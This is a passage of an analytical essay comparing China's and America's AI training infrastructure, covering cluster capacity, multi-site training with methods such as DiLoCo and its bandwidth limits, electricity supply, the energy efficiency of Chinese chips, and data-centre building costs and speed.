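Liu Yunjie of Purple Mountain Laboratories hopes to make up for weaker sites by connecting many of them. If the average card were half as fast as an H100, China's 42 clusters of at least 10,000 cards would equal at least 210,000 H100s. At that minimum, they would have a seventh of Colossus 2's capacity, even if a perfect network connected them and they served no other customers. The real total is larger because some clusters have far more than 10,000 cards, but private companies own many of them and are unlikely to lend them out.

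The network is a serious obstacle too. Two sites that train copies of one model on different data have to combine their changes, or they will end up with two different models. For a model with a trillion parameters, each exchange takes 40 seconds on a 400-gigabit link. If a training step takes 20 seconds and the chips wait for an exchange after every step, they work for 20 seconds in every 60, wasting two-thirds of their capacity. The distance itself adds little delay, since a signal crosses 2,000 kilometres of fibre in about 10 milliseconds.

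More links shorten the wait, but cutting it from 40 seconds to 0.4 takes about 100 of them. Exchanging changes less often is cheaper. Each site trains by itself for many steps and then sends only the total change in its copy. With an exchange every 500 steps, the sites would work for 10,000 seconds and wait for 40, a loss of 0.4 percent. Researchers at Google DeepMind published a method of this kind, DiLoCo, in 2023. In their tests, eight groups of machines communicated 500 times less than usual and produced a model of about the same quality.

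Those models had at most a few hundred million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a leading model. The longer the sites work alone, the further their copies drift apart, and averaging copies that have drifted far can produce a model worse than any one of them. This drift is harder to control with more sites. Each site must also have enough memory for a complete copy, which rules out many small centres. When sites differ in speed, the faster ones wait unless engineers give them more of the work. The method is therefore difficult to use across China's public clusters, which vary widely in size and use chips from several makers.

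Liu's claim that training across 2,000 kilometres is 98 percent as efficient as on one site refers to a real network. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog article by a company that installs data centre equipment, describes the Future Network Test Facility, which began operating on 3 December 2025 and connects 40 cities with about 55,000 kilometres of fibre. The article presents the 98 percent as evidence that computing spread across a continent works, but the strength of that evidence depends on the size of the model the engineers trained. A model with 10 billion parameters has only 20 billion bytes of changes to send, which takes 0.4 seconds on the same link. With steps of 20 seconds, two sites would reach 98 percent efficiency even if they exchanged changes after every step. Reaching the same percentage with a trillion parameters would be a major achievement.

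The efficiency percentage would also need to be reported with a measure of the trained model's quality, because clusters that exchange model updates less often can keep their chips fully busy and still produce a worse model. A convincing test would train the same large model twice with the same number of operations, once at a single site and once across several, and compare the results. Until engineers publish such a test on at least 10,000 cards, the claim is good evidence of the network's quality but weak evidence that distant clusters can replace a large one.

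American companies can also use these methods, and at larger sites. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had connected its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin with dedicated fibre so that they could train models together. The amount of data sent in each exchange depends on the size of the model, so two sites with hundreds of thousands of fast chips each need to send no more than two sites with 10,000 slow ones each. But the larger sites may finish each training step sooner, and would then need faster links or less frequent exchanges to keep their chips busy.

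### Power and building costs

Electricity is China's clearest advantage. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, by Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) for the research firm Rhodium Group, compares countries across the whole AI industry. It rates China ahead in energy, and the G7 countries and their partners dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. American companies have gone to great lengths to get power quickly. SpaceXAI, for example, supplied Colossus 2 from gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, which Epoch AI thinks may have sped up approval.

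Chinese sites need that advantage because their chips use more power for the same work. Huawei's Horinger site has 2.1 kilowatts of computing equipment per H100 equivalent, VNET's campus has 1.8 and Colossus 2 has only 0.85. To match Colossus 2 with the equipment at either Chinese site, a builder would need 2.7 to 3.1 gigawatts. That is a lot of power for one place, but Inner Mongolia is planning on this scale. Trivium China reports that the region intends to invest 731 billion yuan ($108 billion) in computing infrastructure and that projects already in operation account for only 7.5 percent of this. Chip supply would limit the builder long before electricity did, because the project would need close to 1.9 million of Huawei's 910C chips, three times the company's reported plan for 2026.

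Cheap electricity doesn't make up for the inefficiency either. At Inner Mongolia's price of about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a Chinese site pays as much for electricity per unit of computing as an American site paying 10 to 12 cents. American industrial customers have recently paid about 8 or 9 cents on average, so electricity for the same computing probably costs somewhat more in China, though still little compared with the price of the chips. China's power supply helps mainly because a builder can get a large connection without a long wait.

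Epoch AI estimates a capital cost of $6.4 billion for Horinger and $31.2 billion for Abilene, or $79,000 and $31,000 per H100 equivalent. But the estimate for each site works out to about $38 million per megawatt, as it does for Colossus 2, New Carlisle and the Ulanqab campus. Epoch AI evidently applies one rate to the power of every site, so the difference per H100 equivalent comes entirely from the lower energy efficiency of the Chinese chips. We therefore can't tell from its estimates whether Chinese builders or chipmakers charge less.

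China Mobile's two new buildings in Hohhot are better evidence. The construction contract was worth about $3.3 million per megawatt of computing power, compared with a common rule of thumb of around $10 million for American data centres. The contract may leave out cooling or electrical equipment that the American figure includes. Even if the whole difference were a saving, $7 million is less than a fifth of Epoch AI's $38 million, and most of the rest pays for chips, servers and networks. A Chinese site that does less than half as much computing per megawatt would have to save far more than $7 million per megawatt on its buildings to match an American site's cost for the same amount of computing.

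The satellite images also don't show that Chinese builders are faster. VNET's first building in Ulanqab opened 15 months after workers began clearing the land, and the first at Horinger took 20 months, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). The largest sites worldwide typically take less than two years. Colossus 2 went from no working chips in early September 2025 to 280,000 H100 equivalents six weeks later, as many as all of Inner Mongolia had in May 2026.
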